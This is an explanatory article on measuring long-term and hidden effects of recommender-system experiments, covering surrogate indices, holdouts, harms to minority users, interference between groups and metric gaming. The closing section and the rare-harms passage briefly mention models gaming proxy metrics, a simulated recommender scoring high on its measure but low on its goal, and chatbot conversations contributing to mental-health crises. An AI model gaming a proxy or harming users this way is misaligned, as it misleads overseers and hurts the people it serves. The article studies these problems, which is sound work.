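Google and Pandora studied how users learn, but a recommender also learns from its users, which can prolong the effect of a change after the company withdraws it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform.

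The platform wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Celebrities recorded short videos that encouraged people to go to sleep, and the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for users in the treatment group. During the week of the campaign, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

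Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the recommender's data. Some users liked celebrity videos, but the system had rarely shown them any, so it had little evidence of their taste and didn't adjust its recommendations. When users responded well to the campaign's sleep videos, the system learned from those responses and recommended more celebrity content after the campaign ended.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign must have caused the rise in use. The explanation is less certain, since users could also have acquired a new interest and sought out celebrity videos themselves. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with changes in the categories of video the system recommended, and with differences between users who had seen a lot of celebrity content before the campaign and those who had seen little.

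A team that checked only whether the sleep videos reached the right people would have called the campaign a success. The episode also makes results from Google's post-period harder to interpret. If two groups return to the same version of a personalized feed, they still get different recommendations, because the model has learned different things about them. A difference between the groups then reflects both what the users learned and what the model learned.

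### The surrogate index, step by step

Few companies can wait a year for each result, so they try to predict it. A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, used to estimate long-term treatment effects. The method, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed, has three steps:

1. Take past users whose long-term outcome is already known, and fit a formula that predicts it from their short-term behaviour and background.
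2. Apply the formula to each user in a new test.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

If Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term measurements and X what the company knew about the user beforehand, the index is h(S, X), the expected value of Y given S and X. Then:

estimated long-term effect = average h in treatment − average h in control

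Suppose a company wants to know how a ranking change will affect the number of days people open its app in the sixth month. It has two measurements from the first week of the test, the number of days each person opened the app (D) and the number of posts they clicked on (C). Data on past users give this invented formula:

h = 2 + 3D + 0.05C

In the control group, people opened the app on 4.00 days and clicked on 20 posts on average, so the index is 2 + 12 + 1 = 15.00 days. In the treatment group, the averages are 4.02 days and 21 clicks, so the index is 2 + 12.06 + 1.05 = 15.11 days. The company would estimate that the change adds 0.11 days in the sixth month, or 0.7%.

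*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions that make such an estimate valid. The first is that the groups in the test differ systematically only in the version they receive, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once the company knows a user's short-term behaviour and background, knowing which version the user received would not improve the prediction of the long-term outcome. The third, called comparability, is that the relation between short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome is the same for the past users as for those in the test.

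Surrogacy is a strong assumption for a permanent ranking change. A past user who opened the app on four days in a week then used the old ranking for the next five months, while a user in the treatment group will keep getting the new one. The new ranking may keep affecting how often they return in ways that no first-week measurement could capture.

### Why past correlations mislead

Even if the whole effect passes through the short-term measurements, the index can be wrong because of confounding, which occurs when something else influences both short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time open an app often this week and will probably still open it often in six months. In past data, each extra day of use in the first week might go with three more days in the sixth month, mostly because keen users stay keen. Persuading an indifferent user to open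 the app on one more day this week would not necessarily add three days later.

In the example, suppose an extra day this week causes one extra day in the sixth month, and an extra click causes 0.01 days. The true effect is then 0.02 × 1 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.03 days, so the index's estimate of 0.11 is almost four times as large. If the extra clicks are on clickbait, and each one reduces later use by 0.03 days, the true effect is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 days, but the index still predicts a gain of 0.11. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that it can occur when a change raises short-term engagement and lowers retention.

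Random assignment doesn't prevent this error. Among users who opened the app on five days, for example, some in the treatment group did so only because of the new ranking. The treatment users are therefore less keen on average than the control users, and will probably use the app less later, but a formula fitted to past users treats the two groups as equally keen. Adding more short-term measurements makes it more plausible that the index covers every path from the change to the outcome, but differences in keenness that the company can't observe may remain.

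Pandora's experiment shows that estimates from such data can get the direction of an effect wrong. Goli and colleagues also estimated the effect of ads from ordinary variation between listeners, using several standard methods meant to correct for confounding. These methods suggested that more ads would reduce the number of paid, ad-free subscriptions, but in the randomized experiment more ads increased it.

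A surrogate index can also make the result look too certain. If short-term behaviour explains only a small part of the variation in the long-term outcome, the predictions vary much less between users than the real outcomes do. This makes the confidence interval narrow, but the interval accounts only for statistical noise, not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

Even so, an index with these flaws may be good enough for some decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the method on discount offers to subscribers of the *Boston Globe*. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting by revenue over one to six months was not detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice. Targeting by the index produced similar results to targeting by actual 18-month revenue, but Sigerson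 and colleagues point out that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

### Why the short-term version of the outcome is hard to beat

The simplest surrogate, which practitioners call an autosurrogate, is the outcome itself measured early. For example, a company can estimate the effect on daily users in six months from the effect in the first week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Netflix's study of 200 tests used a version that gave each of the first 14 days its own weight.

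The specialists at the workshop agreed that more elaborate indices often do no better than the autosurrogate. An outcome averaged over the whole period includes the early days, so it is bound to agree with the autosurrogate to some extent. The autosurrogate is also easy to explain. If an index built from forty measurements moves, a product manager will want to know why, and may stop trusting it if nobody can answer.

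The autosurrogate also looks good for an arithmetic reason. Multiplying an estimated effect by a positive conversion factor multiplies its standard error by the same factor, so the p-value doesn't change. A team that launches every significant gain will therefore make the same decisions whether the factor is 1 or 7. The specialists mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term result, which is an easier standard to meet than estimating the size of the effect correctly. The size matters when a company has to weigh one outcome against another, such as advertising revenue against future users.

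Some outcomes have no good early measure. Monthly active users can't be counted in a one-week test, and a travel site may have to wait months for a customer's next booking. Early revenue predicts later revenue poorly if a change earns money now by annoying people. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, forecasts each user's future retention and revenue and compares the forecasts between groups, according to *Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics* (2022). The alternative for products such as memberships was to run tests for six months or more.

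### Learning surrogates from past experiments

A company can avoid much of the confounding by learning from experiments instead of from differences between users. Each past experiment becomes one data point, made up of its effects on a short-term metric and on the long-term outcome. If changes that increased saved posts also tended to increase retention, saved posts are a promising surrogate. Keen users alone can't produce this pattern, because random assignment splits them evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences.

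But when effects are small, chance differences still produce the shared noise that Netflix had to remove when it compared decision rules. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that, on average:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + 2ω/n

Here ω is the covariance of the two metrics between individual users, and n is the number of users per group. Suppose changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention, with a true covariance of −1, but keen users both click more and stay longer. If the noise term is 3 with a million users per group, the measured covariance is +2, and clicks wrongly look like a good surrogate for retention. With 15 million users per group, the noise term falls to 0.2 and the measured covariance is −0.8, which has the right sign.

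The company can estimate ω precisely from its whole user base and subtract the noise term. Netflix tried this on 96 comparisons between a new version and a control. In the uncorrected data, the slope relating long-term to short-term effects was about 50% steeper with a million users per experiment than with 15 million. The correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. Netflix used these methods to build the new proxy metric behind the decision rule it later adopted, and by early 2025 it had computed the metric for 257 tests, according to Chou and colleagues.

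The method still needs an assumption about long-term effects that bypass the short-term metrics. If these effects are unrelated to the effects on the metrics, the surrogate correctly estimates the part of the long-term effect that passes through the metrics but misses the rest. If they are related, for example because changes that raise clicks also tend to damage trust in some way the metrics don't cover, even the estimate of that part will be wrong.

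The specialists preferred to learn surrogates from experiments when a company has run enough experiments to do so, but few companies have. A team needs at least as many long experiments as its formula has metrics, and usually many more for a precise result. The experiments should also resemble the changes the team wants to judge. A formula learned from notification tests may fail for ranking changes. It may also fail for later notification tests once teams have started to optimize for the short-term metric.

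### When to trust the north star itself

Sometimes a test measures the north star metric directly, only with too much noise. Netflix can see whether members have cancelled by the end of a test, but a new recommendation algorithm barely changes that number. What should a team do if the proxy metric says launch and the north star says don't? Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends combining them:

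blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The weight a, between 0 and 1, should maximize the total gain in the north star across many experiments. Chou derives an approximate formula for it, which works like a regression that penalizes noisy metrics. The penalty is proportional to 1/n, so it disappears in very large experiments and all the weight moves to the north star.

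With the values in Chou's simulations, the formula puts 93% of the weight on the proxy when each group has 1,000 users, 37% with 5,000 and 11% with 20,000. Effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star in these simulations, so even at a weight of 11% the proxy still noticeably affects the result. For a given test size, the proxy gets more weight if past experiments show that true effects on the proxy closely follow those on the north star. A company with a very good proxy should run more tests, each smaller, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger tests. Netflix has used the approach in one of its experimentation programs.

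Companies can also build long-term predictions into the ranking. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a Spotify system that recommends podcasts by their expected effect over 60 days. People often don't keep listening to the shows they are most likely to try, so a second model predicts how strong a listening habit a person will form with each show after trying it. In one A/B test, the system increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among affected users.

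Maystre and colleagues compared measuring how one recommendation affects months of listening to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They made the problem manageable by assuming that a recommendation's long-term benefit comes from the listener forming a habit of listening to the recommended show. This surrogacy assumption leaves out the benefit of getting someone interested in podcasts generally. Spotify checked the result with a test that lasted the full period being predicted, which few ranking teams do.

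### Holdouts and the treatment that keeps changing

While a surrogate predicts the effect of one change, a holdout can measure the combined effect of many. Facebook and other platforms use holdouts this way, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Some companies base team goals on the difference between the holdout and everyone else after six to twelve months.

A holdout measures the combined effect of small losses that single tests can't detect. It also corrects for the winner's curse. Suppose a team launches 40 changes that each appeared to raise sessions by 0.1%, or about 4% in total, but users who got all of them have only 2.5% more sessions than the holdout. The company learns that its tests overestimated the total gain, but not which changes had smaller effects than estimated.

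The result of a long holdout is also hard to interpret. Suppose a company withholds a new feed from 1% of users in January, then revises the feed in March and again in June. In December, the comparison shows the combined effect of two months of the first version, three of the second and six of the third. It doesn't isolate the effect of the third version, which is what the company wants to know. The two-year result of Facebook's quality holdout has the same problem if Facebook kept changing its ranking during that time.

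The treatment can change without any engineer changing it, because ranking models retrain on new data. If the old and new versions learn from the same logs, the old one benefits from behaviour the new one caused. If the company keeps the data separate, a version with only 1% of users has far less to learn from and may get worse for that reason alone. Neither arrangement shows exactly what would have happened without the launch.

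Long experiments also have practical problems. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn about cookies, the small files many websites use to recognize a browser. When people delete their cookies, the website treats them as new users and may assign them to the other group. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect shrinks even though the real one hasn't. Users who stay for the whole experiment may also differ from those who leave. These problems can create an apparent trend over several months that the change being tested didn't cause.

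Holdouts also take extra work, since engineers have to maintain an old version. At least seven platforms nevertheless run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. The workshop's specialists thought that even a few such tests were worth the effort, because a company can't check a surrogate without knowing some real long-term results.

### Long-term use and users' welfare

All these methods estimate outcomes that matter to the business, such as retention, listening time and revenue. The Facebook and YouTube cases suggest that some low-quality content eventually drives people away, so a company that considers long-term effects may treat its users better than one that counts only this week's clicks. But people can also keep returning to something they would like to use less. The sleep-reminder campaign was meant to get people to put down their phones, yet it was a lasting success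 by the platform's usual metrics.

Companies could use well-being as the long-term outcome, but it is harder to measure. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, ranking changes can alter how often people report specific experiences such as harassment, but they rarely affect satisfaction with the platform, well-being or political polarization enough to show up in a typical experiment. To build a surrogate index for well-being, companies would need long experiments that measured it, and they have mostly recorded activity.

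Better long-term estimates can help a company profit in ways that harm its users. In the later Pandora experiment, researchers used the results to work out which listeners should hear more ads and which should hear fewer. They found that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions without reducing its total advertising profit, but that this might leave listeners worse off.

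## People and harms that the average leaves out

Suppose a new ranking leads 98% of an app's users to visit 1% more often and the other 2% to visit 20% less often. If everyone made the same number of visits before, the average changes by:

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 20% = 0.58%

That gain is nearly twice the average from a successful test of Airbnb's search ranking, so the change would probably ship. If the app has 100 million users, two million of them would get much less out of it. A surrogate index or a year-long holdout could also miss this harm, since both methods normally compare averages.

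The team can't count the people who lost, because each person sees only one version. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much the data can establish. Suppose half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made everyone who would have clicked stop and everyone else start. The share of users harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%, and a bigger test would not narrow the range.

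Knowing more about the users narrows the possible range for the share harmed. If a group's click rate is a under the old version and b under the new one, the share harmed is at least a − b (or zero, if b is higher) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. If half the users are new and their click rate rises from 30% to 40%, while the rate among long-standing users falls from 70% to 60%, the overall rate stays at 50%. But the change harmed between 0% and 30% of the new users and between 10% and 40% of the long-standing ones, which is between 5% and 35% of all users.

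### Looking at slices of users

Teams look for such losses by repeating the analysis on slices of users, such as one country or people with older phones. In a test with 160,000 users per group, a slice containing 2% of them has only 3,200 per group. If the standard deviation of visits equals the mean, the standard error is 2.5% for the slice, compared with 0.35% for the whole test. A 20% loss in the slice would be obvious. To detect a 2% loss reliably, the team would need 40,000 of these users per group, which means two million users per group in the whole test. The team also has to allow for the false alarms that come with checking many slices.

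The loss shows up only if the slice matches the people who lost. If the 2% who lost are spread evenly across countries and devices, every country and device shows a gain of about 0.58%. The company must also have recorded the relevant characteristic before the test. A company that has never asked users about disabilities can't check whether a new ranking works worse for blind users, though asking would mean holding sensitive data. A team also can't safely slice by what people did during the test, such as visiting at least five times, because the new ranking may have changed who did it.

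### LinkedIn's inequality measure

LinkedIn developed a way to notice a growing gap between users without naming the groups in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how the company computes the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality between countries, for both groups in each test. If x is one user's value on a metric such as visits, the index is:

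A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of x)

It is zero when all users have the same value and rises as the values spread out. The parameter ε sets how much the company dislikes inequality and can take any positive value except 1 in this formula.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and everyone on a service makes four visits a week. A new version raises half the users to nine visits and cuts the other half to one, so the average rises from 4 to 5. The numerator is the square of the average square root, ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. An average of five visits, spread this unequally, is therefore worth the same as 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4 visits spread equally. A manager using this ε would see no benefit in the change.

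To find a manager's ε, LinkedIn describes a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers could lower that share to 70%, but total sessions would fall. The manager then gives the lowest total they would accept. An answer of about 749,000 corresponds to ε = 0.5.

LinkedIn applied the measure to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Each month a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, whether they raised or lowered it, and met the people who had run them, many of whom had not intended the effect. Changes that looked neutral on average often affected some members differently from others. One change promoted a feature without any average loss elsewhere on the site, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections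 mostly helped the least active members. So did instant notifications of new jobs, which raised engagement more among poorly connected members, who are less likely to hear of openings through contacts. LinkedIn disguised the exact figures.

The measured effect on inequality depends on who is in the test. If a feature goes only to moderately and highly active members and helps only the moderately active ones, inequality falls within the test but may rise across the site, because inactive members fall further behind. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the inequality index for the whole membership, combining the test results with existing data on everyone else.

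The index measures gaps between users, so it can miss losses. It doesn't change if every user's visits fall by 10%, and it can even improve if the most active users visit less. It also gives little weight to a small group. In the example with 98% winners and 2% losers, it rises by only about 0.0002 at ε = 0.5. A manager would deduct 0.02% from a gain of 0.58% and still launch.

### People a short test misses

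A test includes only people who visit while it is running. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so daily visitors make up two-thirds of the sample instead of half. Even a two-week test has only a 38% chance of including someone who visits on one day in thirty. Under fairly general conditions, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

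WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, tested a search ranking that favoured content a user had looked at in the previous week. Wang, Huang and Han report in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) that 333,870 people entered the test over nine days. For the first four days the test showed a significant rise in the click rate, and a team that stopped then would have launched the change, but from the fifth day on there was no significant effect. The researchers attribute this to active users arriving first and gaining more, because the system had more of their recent behaviour to work with.

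The remedy is to estimate how likely each type of user is to have turned up by a given day. At first, some types have hardly appeared, and no correction is reliable. Later, analysts can give extra weight to underrepresented types, and eventually the sample resembles the population and needs no correction. In the WeChat test, the method gave the right answer two days earlier than the simple comparison. Across 600 WeChat experiments, it raised the rate at which the company identified effective changes by 28–37% and lowered the false positive rate by 17–29%.

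Weighting can't help with people who never appear in the test. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* points out that some tests admit only users with the latest version of an app. This may exclude people whose phones are too old to run it. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company can estimate the effect on absent people only by making assumptions, for instance that they would respond like similar people who did appear.

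### People who have already left

People who gave up on a service before the test are missing too, and some of them left because the old ranking served them badly. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, uses a simple model to show how this can mislead a team. The same number of new users arrives in every period. The current algorithm serves half of them well and half badly. A user's chance of leaving in a given period is:

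(1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations, 0.75 for well-served users and 0.25 for badly served ones, and e is a user's personal inclination to stay, which the system can't observe. Badly served users make up half of the arrivals, but because they leave sooner, they are only a quarter of the people on the service and in any test.

In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises q for the badly served segment to 0.4375 and lowers it for the other to about 0.70. The model's formulas give these results:

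| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, in the test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

Both metrics improve in the test, but the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users. The badly served segment grows quickly after the launch and then levels off. The well-served segment shrinks slowly, because its members rarely left before the launch and leave only slightly more often now. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

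Ma has no data from a real service. In the model, both metrics mislead only if the proportional gain for the badly served users is more than nine times the proportional loss for the others. A company that changes its algorithm often may never reach the long run. The model measures success by the number of users, but a company with a different aim might prefer the new algorithm despite having fewer users in total, because it helps the people the old one served worst.

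### Languages, creators and people outside the service

Many measurements of harm depend on classifiers, models trained to recognise a type of content such as hate speech. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts in one language and 20% in another. If a ranking change adds 10,000 harmful views in each, the team sees 8,000 more in the first language and 2,000 more in the second. In a worldwide total, harm to speakers of the second language therefore counts a quarter as much as the same harm to speakers of the first.

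Facebook's staff described a gap like this in an internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, about "at-risk countries", where they worried that inflammatory posts could lead to violence. For civic and health posts, Facebook had already weakened the downstream MSI term, which favoured posts likely to spread through reshares. But its classifier for civic content had low coverage in many of these countries, so the change missed many civic posts there.

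The team planned to test three changes that don't require a computer to understand the post. One would slow down posts that were moving quickly from person to person, another would reduce the distribution of posts at least two reshares from the original, and the third would extend the existing change to all posts. Each would go to 1% of users for a month in most of the highest-priority countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a control group. A colleague commented that the evidence linked in the note for the second change came only from the United States. Someone replied that Facebook had already launched it in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content. The team also planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation in the new test, but those measurements would have the same gaps as the classifiers unless people labelled samples of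 posts by hand.

Creators and sellers can lose views or sales without any change in the average user's experience. If a new ranking moves a tenth of all views from small creators to famous ones, viewers may spend as much time on the platform as before. The team has to measure outcomes for creators separately, and a test that assigns viewers to the old or new ranking is a poor way to do it. Each creator has viewers in both groups, so a test on 5% of viewers changes the ranking for only about 5% of a typical creator's audience.

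People who don't use the service have no record in its logs. A false rumour may damage the reputation of someone who has no account, while the users who read and shared it may show up in the test as more engaged.

### Harms too rare to count

A serious harm may affect so few people that a test can't detect even a large increase. If a harm affects a share p₁ of users under the old version and p₂ under the new one, the number of users needed for 80% power is roughly:

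n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² per group

Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 would take 7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million users per group. Even with that many users, the team would be comparing about 24 cases with 47.

If a harm's rate doubled from 1 in 100,000, a test with 160,000 users per group would be expected to produce 1.6 cases in one group and 3.2 in the other, too few to support a decision. Finding no cases would be only slightly more reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. On a service with 500 million users, that doubling would harm 5,000 more people.

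The calculation also assumes that the company learns of every case. If a conversation with a chatbot contributes to a mental health crisis, the company may see only that the person stopped writing. Companies can combine several similar tests, or count a warning sign that is more common than the harm, such as reports of bullying. But a warning sign is another proxy metric, and may not increase when the harm does. Studying individual cases can reveal a problem long before metrics do, as when OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o.

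### When one group affects the other

All of these calculations assume no interference, meaning that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users receive. Interference can arise between friends. If a new ranking encourages people to comment, their friends in the control group get more comments and may visit more often too. Both groups then gain, so the difference between them understates the benefit.

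Groups can also compete for the same stock. Suppose a travel site has 1,000 rooms for a weekend and 2,000 visitors looking for one. With the old ranking, 60% of visitors find a room they like and try to book it, compared with 80% with a new ranking. The site shows each ranking to half the visitors, and rooms go to whoever comes first.

| | Visitors | Attempts to book | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
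| Test: old ranking | 1,000 | 600 | 429 |
| Test: new ranking | 1,000 | 800 | 571 |
| Old ranking for everyone | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| New ranking for everyone | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

In the test, 1,400 booking attempts compete for 1,000 hotel rooms, so about 71% succeed. The new ranking appears to raise bookings by 33%, but only because the treatment group takes rooms that people in the control group would have booked. The rooms sold out before the test and will sell out again after a full launch, so total bookings will not rise.

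If the site had 3,000 rooms, nobody would miss out and the test would give the right answer. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) finds conditions under which randomizing the scarcer side of the market removes the main part of the bias, while randomizing the more plentiful side can leave it in place. Rooms are the scarcer side on the travel site, so the test should assign rooms instead of visitors, which is possible if the change affects how a room's listing looks. Every room sells out in both groups, so the test correctly shows no gain.

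The treatment and control groups may also share training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test on a large recommender in which a quarter of countries got an algorithm that recommended more recently published content. People in those countries tried the new items, and their reactions went into the shared data. The control algorithm could then learn which new items were good without showing the bad ones. Viewers in control countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries watched more new content during the test, though other similarities between the countries could contribute to this correlation. If this explanation is right, an ordinary test undervalues algorithms that try out unfamiliar items, because the treatment group is shown the bad items while both groups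 benefit from the good ones it discovers.

*Experimental Design for Matching* (2026) cites research describing situations in which interference biases the estimate without affecting the decision. It also cites a finding that, in tests of recommendation algorithms, interference can reverse the sign of the estimated effect and lead a company to launch the worse algorithm.

### Keeping the groups apart

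A team can assign whole clusters of users, such as countries or circles of friends, so that most of the people who affect one another get the same version. This makes the test much less precise. If each cluster has m users, and outcomes within a cluster have correlation r between any two users, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many users to match the precision of assigning users individually. With 1,000 users per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. Users in different clusters also still affect one another, since people have friends abroad and watch foreign videos.

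A switchback design shows everyone the same version and alternates between versions, perhaps every hour or every day. This stops the versions from competing for the same rooms within a period, but not between periods. If the new ranking sells more rooms on Monday, fewer are left on Tuesday and the old ranking looks worse than it is. A recommender can also carry what it learned in one period into the next. Any fault in the new version affects a large share of users for the whole period.

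In a two-sided design, the team assigns both viewers and creators, or both buyers and listings, to groups. One form, used, for example, to test a boost for new creators, isolates the groups completely, so that viewers in the treatment group see only posts by creators in the treatment group. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this isolation affected the service at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, without changing the ranking. They let 10% of viewers see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators, and another 10% of viewers see such posts from only 10% of creators. The second group spent 12.3% less time on these posts than the first group and watched 19.0% fewer of them to the end. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

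The likely reason is that a smaller pool contains fewer posts that suit a particular viewer very well. If such excellent matches are rare but far better than the rest, the loss follows:

loss = 1 − s^(1/α)

Here s is the share of the pool that remains, and α describes how unusual the best matches are. For viewing time, the results imply an α of about 15. The formula doesn't contain the size of the platform, so on this assumption the loss for a given share doesn't shrink as the platform grows. The formula underestimates the loss in very small groups. With 2% of viewers and creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%, while the formula predicts 21.3%.

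Both groups in a real test suffer this loss, so it mostly cancels out when the team compares them. But the team is then testing the change on a poorer service than the one it will launch on. To keep the loss in viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of all viewers and creators, so only one such test could run at a time. But the alternative can be worse. Shen and colleagues cite a LinkedIn study in which interference through shared budgets produced a bias of up to 230% of the effect.

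Two-sided tests can also let the groups mix and correct the estimate afterwards. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) compares treated buyers looking at treated listings with untreated buyers looking at untreated ones, and uses the mixed pairs to adjust for competition. In its mathematical model, this method understates small effects, while an earlier one overstates them. A team that trusts the model could use the two estimates as lower and upper limits.

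To prevent interference through shared data, engineers can train each algorithm only on its own users' behaviour. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes complete isolation as often infeasible. One problem is that a version with few users has little to learn from, as in a long holdout. Engineers can give each version an equal share of users and leave everyone else out of the comparison, but an algorithm that needs a lot of data will still be at a disadvantage. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering, separate data and complete isolation all reduced the bias from shared data. Clustering helped least in the main comparison, but it was the only one that didn't introduce a new bias by restricting what the algorithms could learn from or recommend.

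### Guardrails when effects spill over

Interference can also make a guardrail fail, because a change may harm places that didn't receive it. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, published in October 2026, describes a ride-hailing company that offers drivers a bonus in selected zones of a city. The bonus draws drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the plan with the most trips overall may leave fewer cars where people already wait longest. The company wants to limit the loss in those underserved zones.

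Past experiments assigned zones at random, but they rarely included the exact combination of neighbours that a new plan would create. The method therefore estimates each zone's trips from similar combinations, and then allows for the error this may cause. For each plan it calculates:

lower limit = estimated change in underserved zones − allowance for borrowed data − allowance for noise

A plan passes if its lower limit is no worse than the loss the company will tolerate. Of the plans that pass, the company picks the one with the largest estimated gain in total trips. If none has a positive estimated gain, the company changes nothing.

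The researchers built a simulation from 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York and invented the effects of the bonus, so they knew which plans were safe. When spillovers hurt only underserved zones, 0.06% of the plans the method selected broke the guardrail, compared with 16% for a rule that relied on the estimates alone. The method declined to choose a plan in about a quarter of runs, and its average gain in trips was 43% smaller.

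This protection depends on knowing how effects spread. The method assumes that a zone responds only to the share of its immediate neighbours that have a bonus. When the researchers instead made effects travel along common trip routes between distant zones, more than half of the selected plans broke the guardrail. After they gave the method the correct routes, it selected no plan in 98% of runs. This problem is harder for a social network, because its operators seldom know all the ways one user's feed affects other people.

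### Outcomes that both groups share

Treatment and control groups live in the same society, even when the experiment separates them perfectly. If a ranking change makes public debate angrier, people in the control group encounter that anger in newspapers, conversation and election results. Both groups change together, so the difference between them may be close to zero. Studies of political effects by outside researchers have the same limitation when they compare individual users.

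A test is also a poor guide to what people will publish once a change applies to everyone. Suppose a new ranking brings 20% more readers to angry headlines. During a test on 1% of users, a publisher that writes such headlines gains 0.2% more readers, too few to notice. After launch it gains 20%, and its competitors have a reason to write angry headlines too. Every reader then sees angrier headlines, including people in a holdout who still have the old ranking.

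Tests that assign creators to groups can measure part of this response. In Snap's experiment, creators in the isolated groups with 10% of viewers received 32.1% less viewing time on their new posts than creators with a larger potential audience, and they posted 2.4% less. But such a test can't show what happens when all creators imitate the most successful ones, because it changes conditions for only some creators while the rest of the platform stays the same. A company could launch a ranking in a few countries first and compare what publishers there produce. However, it would have few countries to compare, each with its own elections and news, and publishers with readers in several countries would spread the new style to countries without the new ranking.

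## Metric gaming by teams, publishers and models

Metric gaming means raising a metric without bringing about the outcome it was meant to represent. Publishers do this when they write angrier headlines because a ranking favours such headlines, and teams and models can do it too. It doesn't require dishonesty, since anyone who tries many things and keeps whatever raises the metric may end up gaming it without noticing.

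### Why a good proxy stops working

A company usually adopts a proxy metric because the proxy and the goal moved together under past changes. Let g be a change's effect on the goal, and e its effect on the exploitable part of the proxy, meaning anything that raises the proxy without helping the goal. The effect on the proxy is:

m = g + e

Suppose that, among past changes, g and e were uncorrelated and e had a tenth of the variance of g. The correlation between m and g is then √(1/1.1), or about 0.95, so the company has good reason to use the proxy.

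Suppose an hour of work on better recommendations raises g by 1 unit, and someone discovers a trick that raises e by 3 units an hour but lowers g by half a unit. A hundred hours spent on recommendations raises both the proxy and the goal by 100, while the same time spent on the trick raises the proxy by 250 and lowers the goal by 50. A team judged by the proxy will choose the trick. The correlation of 0.95 described the changes teams used to make, which didn't include the trick.

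A bigger test doesn't solve this problem, because e is a real effect. Chou shows that a bigger test can even make the problem worse. With the values in Chou's simulations and a correlation of 0.8 between true effects on the two metrics, a change that has no effect on the north star metric passes a test of the proxy alone about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. The intended rate is 5%. The rate rises because the larger test detects smaller movements in the proxy, including those unrelated to the north star metric.

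The damage also depends on how extreme e can get. If g and e follow bell curves with equal variances, about half of even the largest proxy gain is real. If e occasionally takes huge values and g never does, nearly all the highest-scoring changes will score high because of e. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives an example from a simulated recommender. The algorithm estimates satisfaction from the user's stated preferences, which are biased towards what the system has already shown. The setting with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The paper presents this as a warning, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

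Teams also prefer proxies that respond strongly to their changes. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that proxies that were more sensitive in the short term were worse at detecting movements in the long-term north star metric. This is probably because an easily moved metric can be moved in many ways, only some of which help.

### Teams that pick their results

A team can game its metrics by choosing a metric or a group of users after seeing the results, or by stopping the test when the result looks good. Statisticians call this p-hacking.

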